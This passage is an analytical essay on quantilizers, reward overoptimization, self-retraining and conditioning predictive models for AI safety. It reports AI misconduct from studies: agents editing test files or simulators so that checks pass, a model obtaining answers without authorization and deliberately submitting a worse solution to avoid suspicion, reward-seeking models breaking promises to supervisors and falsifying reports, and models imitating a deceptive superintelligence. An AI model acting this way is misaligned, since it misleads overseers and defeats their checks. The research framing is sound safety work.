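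One commenter replied that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer. Their purpose is to be safer than agents that are not generative models, on tasks where the training distribution is safe and mild filtering is enough. The commenter expected the statistical tradeoff to matter less than flaws in the training distribution, and suggested avoiding the cost of repeated draws by training a second model on the filtered outputs. Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no limit, and Jermyn doubted that anyone could find a useful one. (Taylor's bound needs only a finite average under the base distribution, but an average dominated by extreme harms is about as hard to estimate.)

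A third commenter proposed asking only for the work of a fairly good biologist, while retraining the model on its own outputs so that the standard for "fairly good" gradually rises. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden jump from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, but found little comfort in it because a series of small steps could still lead from an average person to a very dangerous model.

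### The likeliest author of a superhuman text

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines in detail the danger of a model imitating an AI. It treats a language model as a predictor of the texts the world would contain, so a prompt is evidence about where a text came from. An exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players in 1990 but almost certainly from a computer by 2022, so a good predictor of the later game should predict a computer's moves.

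Suppose that one text in a million has an AI author, and that an operator asks for a result that a human author would produce with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ and an AI author with probability 2⁻¹⁰. The odds in favour of an AI author are

(10⁻⁶ × 2⁻¹⁰) / 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2³⁰ / 10⁶,

or about 1,000 to 1. The table keeps the other numbers fixed and varies the difficulty for people.

| Chance that a human author produces the result | Likelier author |
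|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | Human, by a million to 1 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | Human, by about 1,000 to 1 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | About even |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | AI, by about 1,000 to 1 |
| 2⁻⁵⁰ | AI, by about a million to 1 |

If an operator samples texts without describing the desired result and keeps only those that contain it, the same share of them will imitate an AI as if the operator had described the result in a prompt.

AI authorship isn't harmful in itself, but if 1% of the AI authors would hide something catastrophic in the text, then about 1% of the successes at 2⁻⁴⁰ are catastrophic, which is ten times a tolerance of one in a thousand. This gives the argument against quantilizers a reason it otherwise lacks for thinking that successes under a learned model might be dangerous even though successes by people are not. It matters even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher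 who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should trust. The training data doesn't have to include any text by such an AI either, because the model only has to assign some probability to one being the author.

Hubinger and colleagues have only slight direct evidence. GPT-3.5 wrote an essay about the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". When the question about who wrote the essay came before the essay itself, the model answered "Sophia". They note that the model's additional training may have biased it toward calling itself an AI.

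The chess comparison has become more relevant to research since AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A model trained on text from late 2026 would reasonably predict that the proof of a famous conjecture has an AI author. If one text in ten had an AI author in the example above, the even point would move from about 30 bits to about 13. A proof checker can reject an incorrect proof whoever wrote it, but Hubinger and colleagues expected this solution to cover very little, because nobody knows how to formally verify most of what people want from a powerful AI.

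They considered several other remedies. Developers could train only on text from before powerful AI existed, but they would lose much useful data. They could remove AI-written text, but a malign superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wanted. The prompt could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, so that human researchers have decades to work without AI. This may help, but there is a limit to how improbable the description can be. A malign superintelligence that already existed could fake any observation, so a description less probable than its existence is better explained by the AI than by the disaster. If the probability that such an AI exists is one in 10,000, the limit is about 13 bits.

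The floor also limits how far an operator can split a task. If the model's predicted year of research goes back into the prompt as the starting point for the next year, the next prediction has to account for a year of research appearing overnight. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer separate parallel runs, which rules out most versions of factored cognition. The number of parallel runs is also limited, because if each run has an independent chance p of imitating a deceptive AI, on average one in every 1/p runs will do so.

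Their most modest proposal is for an operator to try increasingly improbable descriptions and stop when the results no longer improve, since asking for more than a model can deliver raises the odds of an AI author for no benefit. They hope this could still achieve anything that some conceivable group of people could do, which is well above the work of an average person. They consider it essentially impossible to get anything beyond that safely by conditioning alone.

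### Outputs better than the training data

A model can sometimes outperform every person it learned from without imitating an AI. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers to predict human players' moves on the chess site Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating, with no indication of a game's quality except who won. When the researchers set the temperature close to zero, so that the models nearly always picked the most likely continuation, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform those players.

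The improvement comes from something like a majority vote. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than a typical player's move. Ordinary sampling doesn't have this benefit. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every expert answers the same questions and contributes equally, a perfect imitator's average reward equals the average of the experts' rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's.

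Voting can reliably produce a performance that would otherwise be very rare. Suppose a game has 40 difficult positions, and 60% of players find the right move in each. Choosing a random player's move in each position gets all 40 right about once in 750 million games, but the most common move is right every time. Getting all 40 right takes about 29 bits of optimization, even though most players would choose each move. Voting fails wherever most players are wrong, so it cannot supply an insight that only one person in a thousand would have.

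Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later separated this effect from two stronger ones in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They trained models on text by simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places.

| What the experts know | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows a random 20% of the facts and makes independent errors on the rest | Average out the errors | Over 80% correct with 100 experts |
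| Each knows 1% or 10% of the facts and writes mostly about those | Rely on the right expert for each question | Nearly perfect with enough experts |
| No single expert knows both facts needed for an answer | Combine facts from two experts | 34% correct, against 20% for a simple shortcut |

Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised the last result to over 60%. Combining what different people know is probably closer to how discoveries happen than voting is, and some breakthroughs may need little more. But both facts were already in the training data, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

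*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) built sharpening into models by training them on sharpened versions of their own distributions. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21 to 24 percentage points, at least matching published results for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Like power sampling, this training makes a model more consistent but doesn't help it reach rare answers.

With quality labels, an operator can request a level that nobody in the data has reached, but the outputs may not reach it either. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents' performance followed the requested score up to about the best score in the data, then dropped sharply for higher requests.

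Conditioning on a high score can fail even when the training data contains that score, if luck helped produce it. Suppose one action always earns 60 points, and another earns 100 points a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Every record with 100 points contains the second action, so a model asked for 100 points always takes it and earns 10 on average. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) finds that the method needs nearly deterministic outcomes and good coverage of high scores. Research that leads to major discoveries often meets neither condition. A model trained on the careers of celebrated scientists might learn to take long shots.

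### An uncertain imitator in an unfamiliar situation

All of this assumes that the model has learned the right distribution. Cohen and colleagues showed that an imitator in a novel situation has to give some probability to actions that trusted people would never take. Suppose the imitator gives one such action a probability of one in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 could then take that action every time. The quantilizer's density ratio for the action would be 1,000 relative to the imitator and infinite relative to the people.

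Their experiment with Mixtral shows how an agent can exploit this. In a written conversation, the agent played a teacher and the base model played a student. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from the base model to about 14 bits per conversation in some runs and about 29 bits in others.

With the larger limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. These acted as a prompt that led the base model to predict more silence, so staying silent afterwards used almost none of the limit. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching in 89% of comparisons. Longer conversations made the problem worse under the larger limit, because more of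 each conversation came after the switch to silence. A limit that looks strict when averaged over every word can therefore allow a complete change in behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps every hypothesis about the trusted people that remains reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it. If one plausible hypothesis gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

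This would also repair the quantilizer's guarantee. As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do, so a cap of 1/q relative to the imitator is also a cap relative to the people. Requests for help eventually become rare, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. But they would be most frequent in unfamiliar situations, which are common in research that might produce a transformative outcome. If anyone finds a practical approximation, Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow decently superhuman performance, though short of the best possible.

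### Retraining on selected outputs

Developers can make the benefits of selection permanent by training a model on its own best outputs. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of imitating best-of-n outputs makes a model only as good as best-of-n sampling from the original. To improve further, developers have to sample from the new model, select again and retrain.

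If a model perfectly learns the top tenth of its distribution in each round, two rounds give the top hundredth of the original distribution and twelve give the top trillionth. Each round needs only about ten draws per kept output, but the density ratio relative to the original grows tenfold each round, reaching about 2⁴⁰ after twelve. The model also doesn't learn perfectly. No collection of human work contains enough examples to show what the top trillionth looks like, so the later rounds depend on how the model extrapolates.

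Something similar already happens with pictures. The image generator Midjourney offers four images per request, users enlarge the one they prefer, and at least one training dataset consists of the enlarged images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this process mathematically. One round of selection and retraining has the same cap as best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of outputs to choose from, which the paper calls K. If K is very large, t rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round. Eventually only outputs with the highest reward remain. When Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image model for ten rounds on pictures that a classifier rated as likely airplanes, it ended up producing almost only such pictures.

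The online discussion of *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* focused on how quickly a bad behaviour would spread when an agent imitates its own best attempts. Suppose an agent imitates the best 5% of its last 10,000 attempts, and one attempt happens to find a way to cheat that earns an enormous score. A commenter expected a capable model to switch to cheating at once. The author replied that only one of the 500 imitated attempts would be a cheat, so the agent would cheat about 0.2% of the time.

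The author's arithmetic is right for an agent that imitates its records faithfully, but it leaves little time to react. At a rate of 0.2%, the next 10,000 attempts include about 20 cases of cheating, all of them in the top 500, so the rate rises to 4%. The following 10,000 include about 400, and the rate rises to 80%. A model that generalizes from a few examples would reach that rate sooner.

Mixing in original data can stop the drift. Let s be the share of selected outputs in each round's training data, with the rest always coming from the original distribution. If M is the largest density ratio so far, the next round's is at most

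(1 − s) + s × K × M.

When s × K is below 1, this never exceeds (1 − s)/(1 − sK) in any number of rounds. With a choice among four outputs (K = 4) and 20% selected data (s = 0.2), the limit is 4. Ferbach and colleagues prove the corresponding limit on KL divergence. In their experiments, the mixture kept the image model's output varied while its average reward still rose.

The condition is strict, however. For an agent that keeps the top 5%, K is 20, so selected outputs must make up less than 5% of the data. Keeping half the data human, as the essay suggests, does not meet the condition. Cheating outputs that start at one in a trillion could grow about tenfold per round and make up the entire selected half after about a dozen rounds. A mixture that does meet the condition leaves the model close to where it started, so the guarantee holds, but the model does not reach the distant outcomes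 that the retraining was meant to reach.

Other work tries to control the process without keeping the model so close to the original. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting preferences to keep outputs diverse. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies how far errors in the reward can push a retrained model off course, assuming no error exceeds a fixed size. That assumption rules out the most worrying case here, in which a rare plan gets a hugely inflated score.

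Operators who want to optimize further could measure the catastrophe probability again after every round. With q = 0.1 and a tolerated risk of one in a thousand, each new model needs a catastrophe probability of at most one in 10,000. About 55,000 harmless samples per round would support this bound across all twelve rounds with 95% joint confidence. The total is under 700,000 samples, compared with more than three quadrillion to justify the same 40 bits from the original distribution. The audits would have to test the exact model in use, since retraining can give different results each time. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), training on a model's own correct answers to hard problems produced accuracies of 43% with one random seed and 37% with another.

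This is the most promising way to keep a guarantee over many rounds, because it replaces one impossible measurement with twelve feasible ones. It works only if people can recognize a catastrophic plan by reading it. If the same people choose the training data, each round will favour the harmful plans they fail to recognize, and their audits will miss those plans too.

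## Whether the danger lies in the strength of optimization or in the proxy

A quantilizer limits how strongly an agent selects for high-scoring plans, which is the right remedy if strong selection makes agents dangerous. If the danger comes from bad scores, operators with a good score could select as strongly as they liked. If it comes from the plans themselves, neither milder selection nor a better score would help much.

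Some writers argue that strong selection is dangerous because every score has errors and a strong enough search finds them. Others think strong selection is harmless when the criterion is right. A chess program that searches more positions for a win, for example, just gets better at chess. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that any plan powerful enough to achieve a transformative outcome is dangerous, whatever produced it.

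These views conflict less than they seem to. If a score counted everything people care about, the top plan would be good by definition. Scores that measure the task exactly but ignore everything else are a harder case. One example is a score based only on whether any cancer cells remain in a patient. Let p again be the success probability and r the share of successful plans that also cause a catastrophe. A quantilizer with an exact score and q = p always succeeds, and it causes a catastrophe with probability r. Lowering q further doesn't change that risk, because all successful plans have the same score and the quantilizer picks among them at random, but r may already be large. With an inexact score, lowering q further can raise the risk, because extra selection favours plans whose scores are too high.

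### What selection does to an imperfect score

In the usual mathematical model of Goodhart's law, a plan's score is its true value plus an error. Suppose the value and the error are independent, and true value is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the base distribution.

If both follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the expected true value of a plan with score s is

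s × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²),

where σ_V and σ_E are the standard deviations of the true value and the error. If these are equal, half of any score is real. A plan with a higher score is then always better on average, however far the operators go.

Now suppose the error is heavy-tailed, so that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t² for any t above 1. The table gives the average true value of the plans a quantilizer keeps.

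| Fraction kept (q) | Gaussian error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.88 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.38 | 0.06 |
| 1 in a million | 3.50 | 0.002 |
| 1 in a trillion | 5.07 | 0.000002 |

When the error in the score is heavy-tailed, it is best to keep about the top fifth of plans by score. Stricter selection mostly adds error. A plan with a score of 1,000 could be 1,000 standard deviations better than average, but it is far more likely to be an ordinary plan whose score is 1,000 too high.

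The same tail explains Kwa and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. In this example, one plan in a trillion is overrated by more than a million, and those plans are overrated by two million on average. If an agent copied the base distribution but took one of these plans once in every thousand decisions, its average score would rise by about 2,000 with a KL divergence of only about 0.03 bits, and its true value wouldn't change. If the error were Gaussian, choosing from the most overrated trillionth of plans equally often would add about 0.007 to the average score.

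In the heavy-tailed column, true value falls back to 0, the value of an average plan. So independent errors make strong selection useless but not harmful. If the base distribution is what competent people would do, the agent does something a competent person might have done.

Harm occurs only when error comes with damage, as when the hospital improves its recorded waiting times by falsifying them. Suppose every point of error also does 0.1 points of damage. With one-in-a-million selection, Gaussian error does about 0.35 points of damage, leaving a gain of more than 3, while heavy-tailed error does about 200 points. The result here depends on both the strength of selection and the shape of the error distribution, and at a given strength the shape can determine whether the result is good or terrible.

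The best-known early measurements of this effect are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves fitted

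best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With best-of-n sampling, the gain is greatest at d = α/2β and gone at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, it would peak at about 9 bits of KL divergence and disappear at about 36.

Later work has found the same decline in other settings, including Huang and colleagues' experiments with school arithmetic. But changing the score can help a lot. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that graded each investigation separately. Under both, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

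They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and spent half the training on checking that the auditor raised no false alarms about harmless models. This setup was much harder to exploit. After three passes through the training data, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and it almost never raised a false alarm. This favours the view that the proxy is the main problem. However, the judge is still a proxy, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would still work under much stronger optimization.

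### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Improving the score may still not prevent catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which almost any fixed score leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, such as whether a cancer is cured, because a designer can use them to reward an agent for doing something nobody knows how to do.

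One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could forbid this trick after discovering it, but nobody can list all such tricks in advance.

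In the formal model, a designer has a true reward function, which assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy reward function that carries some amount of information about the true one. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The *contemporary value* is the best average result from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, such as that of a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. They interpret this value as the state of affairs before anyone deploys the AI. The *primordial value* is the best average result when a very capable agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect it to be close to zero and far below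 the contemporary value, because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a chosen threshold between these two values.

Let T be that threshold, and let B be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward behind it. The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. Let A be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. To keep the agent above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

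(1/A) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

bits of information about the true reward. The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/A is there because a safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

If T is 0.5 and B is one in a million, the part in brackets is about 9 bits. If attainability is one in a billion, the designer must then supply about 9 billion bits, or a little over a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues think realistic figures are far larger. An outcome for the coding agent is a complete record of everything it will observe. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

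That estimate seems to confuse two quantities that also differed in the earlier discussion of mathematical proofs. Describing one exact record may take terabytes, but the designer only needs to pick out *some* safe record, which takes far fewer bits if safe records are common. With T at 0.5, the part in brackets reaches a terabyte only if B is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. B could be that small for raw records, since nearly all of them would be gibberish, but then a short rule against gibberish would exclude almost all the bad ones.

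The theorem doesn't allow for such a rule, because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learns one blackout is bad therefore learns nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups that each share a single reward. The formula stays the same, except that A now refers to the most attainable group. They argue that A would still be tiny if all outcomes in a group were attainable in the same situations. But a broad group such as "the grid keeps running roughly as it does now" might be attainable in most environments. If its attainability were one half, the required information would drop to about 18 bits, and the theorem would no longer show that safety is hard to specify.

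The theorem also applies less to quantilizers than to maximizers. It covers an agent that searches every possible policy using only an objective about outcomes, fixed before the agent learns anything. A quantilizer also has a base distribution, which contains much information about which *actions* people consider acceptable. With a bad score, searching human plans may lead back to an average human plan, as in the heavy-tailed example, while searching every attainable outcome leads to an arbitrary arrangement of the world. So the theorem is better understood as a reason to have a base distribution than as a reason to doubt that one helps.

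### Limited capability and its rewards

A further theorem concerns agents under a limit. The agent now starts from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing, and it chooses a probability distribution over policies that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting policies).

Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy and some positive optimization pressure λ give an average result above the contemporary value. They call this "Goldilocks' law" and write that constraining capabilities by the right amount "yields valuable outcomes". The only substantial condition is that the starting policies must sometimes differ in true value.

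"Valuable" here means better than the contemporary value by any amount. The proof uses a proxy that is a small multiple η of the true reward plus Gaussian noise. It shows that at λ = 0, the agent's true performance rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. That rate is positive, so a small enough increase in λ must help. But if η is 0.01 and the starting policies have a standard deviation of 0.1, the rate is only 0.0001. If that rate held until λ = 1, true performance would improve by a ten-thousandth of the best possible reward.

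The theorem does not show that the right amount of optimization pressure reaches a transformative outcome. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, a pressure of λ can make a policy at most e^λ times as likely as it was at the start. Making a policy with a starting probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ nearly certain would take a λ of about 28, and the proof covers only pressures close to zero. The starting policies in the robot example are also untrained networks, which have practically no chance of curing cancer. Under the same mathematics, a base distribution of skilled people would be a much better starting point, because their plans vary more in true value and some are very good.

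Marklund and colleagues recognize that limiting capability also limits what an AI can achieve. They suggest that an agent could instead keep learning what people want while it acts, a case their theorems don't cover.

### Plans that are dangerous whoever writes them

Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect a better way to score the task to solve the problem. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* explains their kind of reasoning through a paraphrased conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. The example is a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth argues that most of the plans that work rely on systems that pursue goals and acquire resources, because this is a simple and effective way to accomplish almost anything. Most of these plans acquire resources in ways that are bad for people, because human values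 take far more bits to specify than the pursuit of a goal does.

On this view, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with the outcome pump, the list of plans is dangerous before any agent chooses from it. People who only read an AI's plans might have to read a huge number to find a good one, and might not recognize the bad ones.

How convincing this is depends on how the list weights its plans, as with Bensinger's similar claim about random successful plans. If respecting human values takes 100 extra bits, a list that favours simple plans puts 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight on harmful successes as on harmless ones, so r is practically 1. A list weighted by what people would write puts much less weight on harmful successes, because hardly anyone who wants to cure cancer would accept a cure that kills everybody.

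One commenter tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure in every case, but it clearly fails for chess, and the commenter guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, which AI has since helped to prove. Its defenders therefore have to explain why curing cancer would be dangerous when playing chess is not.

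Another commenter proposed that a task is safer the easier it is and the more isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves the world at every step. This proposal seems plausible, but it leaves open how hard or how entangled with the world a task must be before it becomes dangerous.

Several people objected that even chess is unsafe as a task for an arbitrarily powerful optimizer, which might acquire computers to avoid every error or drug the grandmaster. The commenter who made the list agreed but thought this was irrelevant, because safety depends on the *first* AI that can do a task, and that AI may be much better at science than at taking over the world. Evolution shaped people strongly to pursue goals in the world and hardly at all to do abstract mathematics, so a machine might surpass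 them at research while being much less goal-directed. Yudkowsky expects intelligence and goal-directedness to be too closely linked for that.

A quantilizer's operators need to know r only for their own task and base distribution, so they don't have to settle this question in general. The examples suggest that r varies enormously from case to case.

### When a computer can check the answer

Of all practical tasks, formal mathematics comes closest to having an exactly right criterion, and so to being a case where more selection adds no risk. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of how elegant or persuasive the proof is.

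Even so, a small flaw in a nearly exact checker can matter under strong selection. If the flaw lets through one false proof per billion candidates, and only one candidate in a trillion is a correct proof, then about a thousand false proofs pass for every correct one. Developers can reduce this danger by checking each proof with several independently written checkers. A more ordinary risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. A checker can't detect that, because it has access only to the formal statement.

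The checker also does not detect side effects, because it examines only the finished proof. A system with internet access could break into other computers for extra processing power and still submit a valid proof. Operators can prevent much of this by running the search in isolation. If they are worried about the text itself, they can discard the proof and keep only the verdict. One bit per theorem leaves almost no room for a hidden message, but the operators would lose everything a mathematician could learn from reading the proof.

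Isolating the search doesn't prevent harm that comes from the choice of problem. Suppose someone asks for a fast method of factoring large numbers, along with a proof that it works. Even if the proof were flawless and the search had no side effects, publishing the result could expose much of the world's encrypted communication. A proof checker can't measure whether a correct answer does harm, because that depends on what people do with it.

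An exact test also has to be protected from the agent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research trained on programming tasks. The reward depended on unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the right answer, and both models learned to edit the test files. The paper also cites a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without authorization, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

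In these cases, the criterion correctly defined a good answer, and the failure occurred because the agent could change the test or get around it. An agent that works on the same machine as its tests has this opportunity, which a quantilizer would remove if it drew programs from a fixed model and tested them on a separate machine.

### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Reinforcement learning can create another problem even when every grader rewards only good work. A model might learn to do what its users want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call the second kind of model a *reward-seeker*. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both models behave identically, so training cannot select the first over the reward-seeker.

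To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model learned about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one experiment, the first copy's documents stated that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite, while the second copy's documents reversed these preferences. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy adopts the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader and not the users.

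The conflict was necessary because a simpler version had failed. When the documents mentioned only one authority's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each version to cover three coding styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Later versions followed the grader more, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Results changed comparatively little between versions when the grader was not part of the conflict, so the later versions weren't just more responsive to documents in general.

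Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

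The late version is the more honest of the two when honesty appears to be rewarded, but by far the less honest when honesty doesn't appear to be rewarded. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators. Redwood's test-editing models also followed the grader more than the original models did. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

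These results are striking, but the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and the tasks were mostly short. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Training may affect Olmo differently, but Højmark and colleagues had also warned that a negative result on a new model could reflect a poorly tuned test, since they had to adjust their own extensively.

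There is a simple mathematical reason to expect such traits to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If a trait belongs to fixed answers and training only changes how often the model gives each one, then

change in the trait's average level = covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability.

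A trait therefore becomes more common whenever it tends to accompany rewarded answers, whether or not it caused the reward. Suppose 1% of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants, and each update makes such answers 20% more common relative to the rest. After 26 updates, more than half of the model's answers would involve such guessing.

Variety in training may strengthen this effect. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough diversity can compensate for a low starting probability. If training rotates through a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them gets its 20% boost in odds once per rotation. The habit of guessing what the grader wants could get that boost a hundred times, which would multiply its odds by about 83 million. That is more than 26 bits of optimization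 toward a trait nobody asked for, and it could happen even if every grader were accurate.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) aims to replace such arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests on several reinforcement-learning systems. If the method is reliable, developers could find which part of their training encourages a bad trait and change that part without weakening the training as a whole.

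All this weakens the claim that strong optimization is harmless if the criterion is right. The claim may hold for choosing among finished answers, since selecting from a fixed model doesn't change the model. It is much less likely to hold for training, where the strength of optimization affects what kind of agent results. This also matters to anyone who uses a trained model as a base distribution. If operators audited the late version of o3 when it had learned that graders reward honesty, they would see it break 9% of its promises. If they then used it where finishing the task seemed to be what counted, the true rate could be nearly ten times as high, and a budget based on the audit would be wrong by the same factor.

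### Agents that optimize an evaluation

The researcher Alex Turner had objected on related grounds to designs in which an agent searches for the plan that its evaluator rates highest, because such an agent is also searching for ways to fool the evaluator. He gave the example of planning a pleasant day. Most people imagine some options and pick one that seems fun, but a person who wanted to maximize how fun a plan seems would accept one that tricked them into expecting a good time they wouldn't have.

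Turner distinguishes an agent whose final aim is a high evaluation from one that simply has an evaluator. An agent can be good at achieving its goals without aiming for a high evaluation, just as a person can enjoy life without trying to manipulate their own sense of fun. Turner thinks much of the supposed difficulty of alignment comes from assuming a design in which the agent and its evaluator are opponents.

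The person who proposed the rule that sets q from the score's error disagreed, arguing that any useful agent has to do something equivalent to optimizing against an internal evaluation. They also complained that Turner offered no concrete alternative, but withdrew the complaint after Turner pointed to later essays that describe one.

Turner and a colleague, Garrett Baker, had also argued that quantilizing doesn't solve the problem, or at least leaves important questions open, such as which base distribution to use and where to put the cutoff. The rule's author answered that the base distribution should imitate people, or at least consist of plans whose results people can evaluate, and that the rule itself sets the cutoff. The author conceded that this would limit the agent's abilities and tempt developers to remove the limit.

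Turner's worry and the reply can both be right, but at different strengths of selection. Suppose one plan in a million from the base distribution would fool the evaluator into giving it a top score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 decisions, so its plans would rarely fool the evaluator. If q is one in a million, every plan it picks could be one that fools the evaluator. Its choices could then be the same as those of an agent that tries to deceive the evaluator, even though the quantilizer doesn't try to.

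## Large benefits from modest AI without a single decisive task

A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of human plans would rarely fool its evaluator, but nobody expects it to perform a pivotal act. If a safe outcome requires such an act, as Yudkowsky argued, the quantilizer is almost useless. It could be much more useful if many ordinary improvements can add up to a safe outcome, as several of his critics believe.

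### Acts and processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch published two essays on pivotal acts in 2022. The first, from April, argued that merely planning one causes harm. A laboratory that intends to destroy its competitors' hardware has to hire people willing to attack other companies, and they may not trust one another for long. If competitors learn of the plan, they have good reason to be afraid and to hurry. Critch also thought the usual argument for these plans left out a step. Even if some careless project will eventually destroy the world unless someone stops it, the first careful developer doesn't have to be the one who stops it. That developer could show influential outsiders what its AI can do, and they could help bring in regulation.

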